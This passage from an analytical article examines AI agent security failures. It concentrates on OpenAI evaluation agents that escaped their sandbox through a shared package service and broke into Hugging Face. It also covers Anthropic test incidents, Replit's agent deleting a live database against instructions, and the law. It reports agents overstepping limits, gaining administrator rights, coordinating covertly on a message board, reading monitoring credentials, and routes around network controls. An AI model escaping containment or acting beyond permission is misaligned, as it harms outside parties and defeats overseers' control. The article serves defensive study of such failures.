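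One of their examples is a customer support agent whose developers add a scheduling tool without reviewing its permissions. An attacker takes over the tool. Because the agent relies on permission checks made when it started instead of checking each request, the attacker can use the agent's account management functions and then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The example combines failures of least privilege, complete mediation and segmentation. The agencies published it ten weeks before the breach, as advice that no organisation had to follow.

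### Eleven attacks on real products

Christodorescu and colleagues had also analysed 11 attacks on products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Code and the code editor Cursor, and named the principles each attack violated. The counts below are based on their descriptions. Most attacks appear under more than one principle.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example of a missing control |
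|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | Nothing kept a stranger's message from directing Copilot's searches of private email |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin had a tool that could open any network port to the public |
| Complete mediation | 4 | Some command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without fully checking it |
| Tamper resistance | 3 | The coding agent Amp could edit the settings that listed which commands it could run without approval |
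| Protection against social engineering | 1 | An agent followed a web page's instructions of the kind that scammers give people |

Tamper resistance means that an attacker cannot change the parts of a system that enforce its rules.

Information flow appears in every case largely because these attacks rely on outside text or files to influence the agent. The least-privilege count is more informative because, in those six cases, narrower access could have limited the damage even after the attacker misled the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate different weaknesses, so the counts don't measure how common each one is.

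Some of the gaps were oversights in otherwise sensible controls. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that can send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer using it had switched off approvals. In at least one case, the fix came after the attack. OpenAI added a check on the web addresses that ChatGPT may contact, which made it harder to send out a user's conversations.

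### The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the breach gives enough dates to follow each control over three months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They ran in isolated environments with no direct internet access. They installed software through a package service, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Many research workloads, for both training and testing, shared one credential for it.

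| Date in 2026 | Event | State of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes an arbitrary file to the package service, the first known case | Agents can store files in a service that OpenAI provided for obtaining packages |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking for a missing file, and others soon begin leaving notes | The service connects agents that work on separate tasks |
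| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service | Around this time an internal team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access, but the route stays open |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service | The shared credential gives them a starting point |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to ExploitGym | Staff on call advise that the evaluation need not stop |
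| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over the service | OpenAI rebuilds it, removes the shared credential from new workloads and blocks the known flaws |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | The rebuilt service is still available to agents |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | The earlier fixes don't cover the route they use |
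| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym | Agents have also gained wide access to OpenAI's own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July | It blocks the evaluation, cuts outbound access and requires micro-virtual machines |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Staff worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the evaluation continued. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

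According to the technical report, OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so the bigger failure was in deciding how to respond to them. The alerts contradict an earlier comment by Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI, who told The Stack soon after the breach became public that OpenAI seemed to have done no monitoring of the environment beyond recording the models' outputs.

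The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the route that agents had just used, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But the service was still connected to systems outside the sandbox, and agents found another way through it about 47 hours after it came back online. OpenAI had fixed specific flaws, but it needed to limit what the service could reach regardless of which flaw an agent found next.

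On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then reached the internet through the package service, which had its own connections.

The six agencies had warned in the government guidance that an attacker might steal a shared credential, but OpenAI had given this one to the agents. They used it to leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw, so agents working on separate tasks could pool what they learned. Separate credentials would have made each note easier to trace. To prevent the notes, those credentials would also have had to block agents from storing anything in the service.

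### Permissions at Hugging Face

Excess access on Hugging Face's side made the breach worse. Agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, 14 of which gave them write access to the platform. They then ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of the system to administrative control of several clusters (groups of machines that software manages together).

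A credential with narrow permissions worked better. One agent obtained a production server's temporary credential and could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for broader listings and stored secrets. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions during the attack failed. Because the agents made so many attempts, a few overly broad credentials were enough.

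### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's later changes closely match the gaps. It took the emergency measures from 20 July and described the permanent ones in August, when some were still under way.

| Gap before the breach | Change afterwards |
|---|---|
| Many workloads shared one credential for the package service | OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to the service, then removed the service from that environment |
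| The service offered an indirect route to the internet | High-risk workloads can have no direct or indirect internet access, except through a controlled cache when a task requires it |
| Virtual-machine isolation was not a requirement for every workload | High-risk or untrusted code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine |
| Agents could get around the network limits once they controlled a shared service | Two separate layers limit the network, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster |
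| A compromised service could open new network connections | Gateways and independent firewalls restrict traffic, with further controls against changing those limits |
| Other shared services could provide a similar way out | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing them |
| Staff could let an evaluation continue after a serious alert | Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

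The two network layers follow the principle that controls should fail independently. On 19 July, agents that had moved through OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A monitoring tool gives less protection if the agents it monitors can obtain its credentials.

Most of these controls already existed. On 1 July, ten days before the breach, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk recommending micro-virtual machines for agent sandboxes. He warned that an overzealous model might try to take control of the system it ran on. The Stack also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI did not make micro-virtual machines compulsory across the research environment until 20 July, after the breach.

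They wouldn't have been enough anyway, because the package service was a way around them. Keirstead argued that agents didn't need to contact such a service, because they could ask a person or a separate agent to put the package in a folder they can read but not change. This is slower, but the agent gets the package without connecting to the service.

### Safeguards that OpenAI left out of the tests

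To measure its models' capabilities, OpenAI ran these agents without protections that its customers get: classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, system prompts that tell deployed models to stay within bounds, and auto-review, a model-based check on risky actions.

OpenAI argues that these safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the breach, Codex's production harness and system prompt cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

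The company ran these tests itself, with hindsight, and even a much lower rate of attacks can be too high. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents attacked outside systems in 20% of runs without the safeguards and 0.2% of runs with them. About two in every 1,000 runs would still involve an attack, and in this incident, agents shared what they found with the others.

The comparison is also of little help to a laboratory that needs to run tests with the safeguards off. Such a laboratory has to depend on the sandbox, the network limits and the people watching the alerts, so those need to be stronger in research than in an ordinary product. OpenAI did the opposite and used several protections for customers that it did not use in research.

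OpenAI has since extended one of these controls, software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It had used the software mainly on its internal coding agents, and now also uses it in training and evaluations of its leading models. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have given staff time to act, but the alert would have helped only if they had stopped the evaluation, which they did not do on 27 June.

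### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500), in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest was in April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three months.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a mistake in another company's test environment that left the models connected to the internet. As at OpenAI, the models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards. A test that tried to reach an outside address before each evaluation could have found the mistake, and is a simpler control than the one missing in OpenAI's case.

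Anthropic announced its main changes on 31 August. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists hardened sandboxes, real-time monitoring and stricter controls on training. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also set new rules for outside testers and temporarily moved 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic also paused some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

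In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a stronger barrier around the sandbox would not have addressed the problem. A test that needs the internet requires limits on which sites the agent may contact and what it may do there.

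Anthropic has also changed its pre-release audits. In a later assessment of the incidents, it acknowledged that the audits had given no warning of behaviour this serious. They now include a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules, to see whether the model breaks them. OpenAI's findings suggest that this test is useful. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

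### A coding agent and a live database

Agents have also caused damage in ordinary use. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it to make no changes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this case as their example of a rogue agent. It was also a failure of access control, because an agent doing development work could write to the live database and the only safeguard was an instruction in ordinary language.

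Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said within days that the company had begun to separate development and live databases automatically. Software teams had done this for decades, so Replit was applying an established control to an AI agent. The separation protects customers even if the agent ignores an instruction again, as long as the agent has no credential for the live database.

### How long the changes took

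| Incident | Missing control | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes live data, July 2025 | Separate development and live databases | Replit begins separating them automatically | Days |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, 26 May 2026 | Limits on the package service and separate credentials for it | OpenAI removes the shared credential from new workloads and blocks known flaws on 5–6 July | About six weeks |
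| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Isolation that covers shared services | OpenAI cuts outbound access and requires micro-virtual machines from 20 July | Nine days from the start of the breach |
| Anthropic's models enter real systems, from April 2026 | A working block on internet access during tests | Anthropic announces stronger sandboxes, monitoring and rules for testers on 31 August | At least four months from the first incident |

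The delay depends heavily on when one starts counting. OpenAI contained its agents nine days after they began breaking into Hugging Face, but almost eight weeks after they first reached the internet through the package service. Most of Anthropic's delay came before it knew about the incidents, and it announced its main changes a month after disclosing them.

These companies could react much faster than Microsoft did with the Windows firewall, because they controlled the systems that needed changing. OpenAI could remove a service from its research environment without asking millions of customers to accept the change. Companies may not be able to react as fast when agents run on customers' own computers.

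### What the law required

When OpenAI's breach and Anthropic's incidents happened, the law gave developers no detailed rules on what an agent may access. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, April 2026) found that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent". The Act still covers agents, because its definition of an AI system includes software that works with varying autonomy and influences its surroundings. But the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026.

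The duties depend on the agent's use. An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk and must meet requirements on cybersecurity, logging and human oversight, while a customer service agent often has to meet only transparency rules. Nannini and colleagues argue that the cybersecurity requirement implies limiting a high-risk agent's privileges through controls outside the model. This is their interpretation of the Act, which has no rule on least privilege for agents.

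Technical standards could make the requirement more precise. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish theirs in the last quarter of 2026, but OWASP's list of risks came too late for them to use in drafting the cybersecurity standard. Nannini and colleagues advise companies to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. A developer would need much the same list to choose narrow permissions.

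The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments effective from 27 July postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the amendments in November 2025, so the postponement was not a response to the breach. Even without the postponement, the duties might not have applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the attack.

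Like the six agencies, authorities in Singapore and China recommend least privilege for agents. Their guidance is no more binding, and a company that ignores it breaks no specific rule on agents' permissions.

In the United States, the legal response came after the harm. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and Axios reports that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. According to SC Media, OpenAI told lawmakers that it was developing automated shutdown. Such investigations can encourage other companies to act earlier by making carelessness more expensive, but they don't show developers which permissions to remove.

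### Controls that came first

Developers proposed or built several important controls for agents without waiting for a public disaster. Willison described the dual-model pattern in 2023. Claude Code had a sandbox in 2025, and Codex had a sandbox and auto-review by April 2026. Anthropic moved credentials out of its hosted agents' reach as a precaution.

Whether these controls came before an incident depends on what counts as one. Nobody had reported a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but researchers had been demonstrating prompt injection for years, and Invariant Labs demonstrated its GitHub attack several months before Anthropic described Claude Code's sandbox. The designers were acting on evidence of weakness, much as Chrome's designers learned from flaws in other browsers. Failures that companies never published may also have influenced these designs.

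OpenAI's research environment had early controls too. It kept agents off the public internet by default in the runs that led to the breach, supplied packages from an internal copy and monitored the network. The first known attempt to get out through the package service failed on 8 May, so some of these controls worked. If every later attempt had also failed, there would probably have been no public report.

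So developers do take some precautions before an incident forces them to. In both OpenAI's case and Replit's, a suitable control already existed, but the company had not applied it everywhere an agent could do harm. After the incidents, OpenAI extended its control to a research environment, and Replit extended its control to a live database.

That extension was expensive for OpenAI. In his SC Media column, Ziv Karliner cites the company's account of engineering costs, delayed research and staff moved to security work, with its largest planned training run of one kind still on hold in late August. He notes that nobody knows what preventing the breach would have cost. Stopping ExploitGym on 27 June would have interrupted one evaluation, but by 20 July OpenAI had to rebuild a compromised cluster, including its database and storage, and help another company investigate a break-in.
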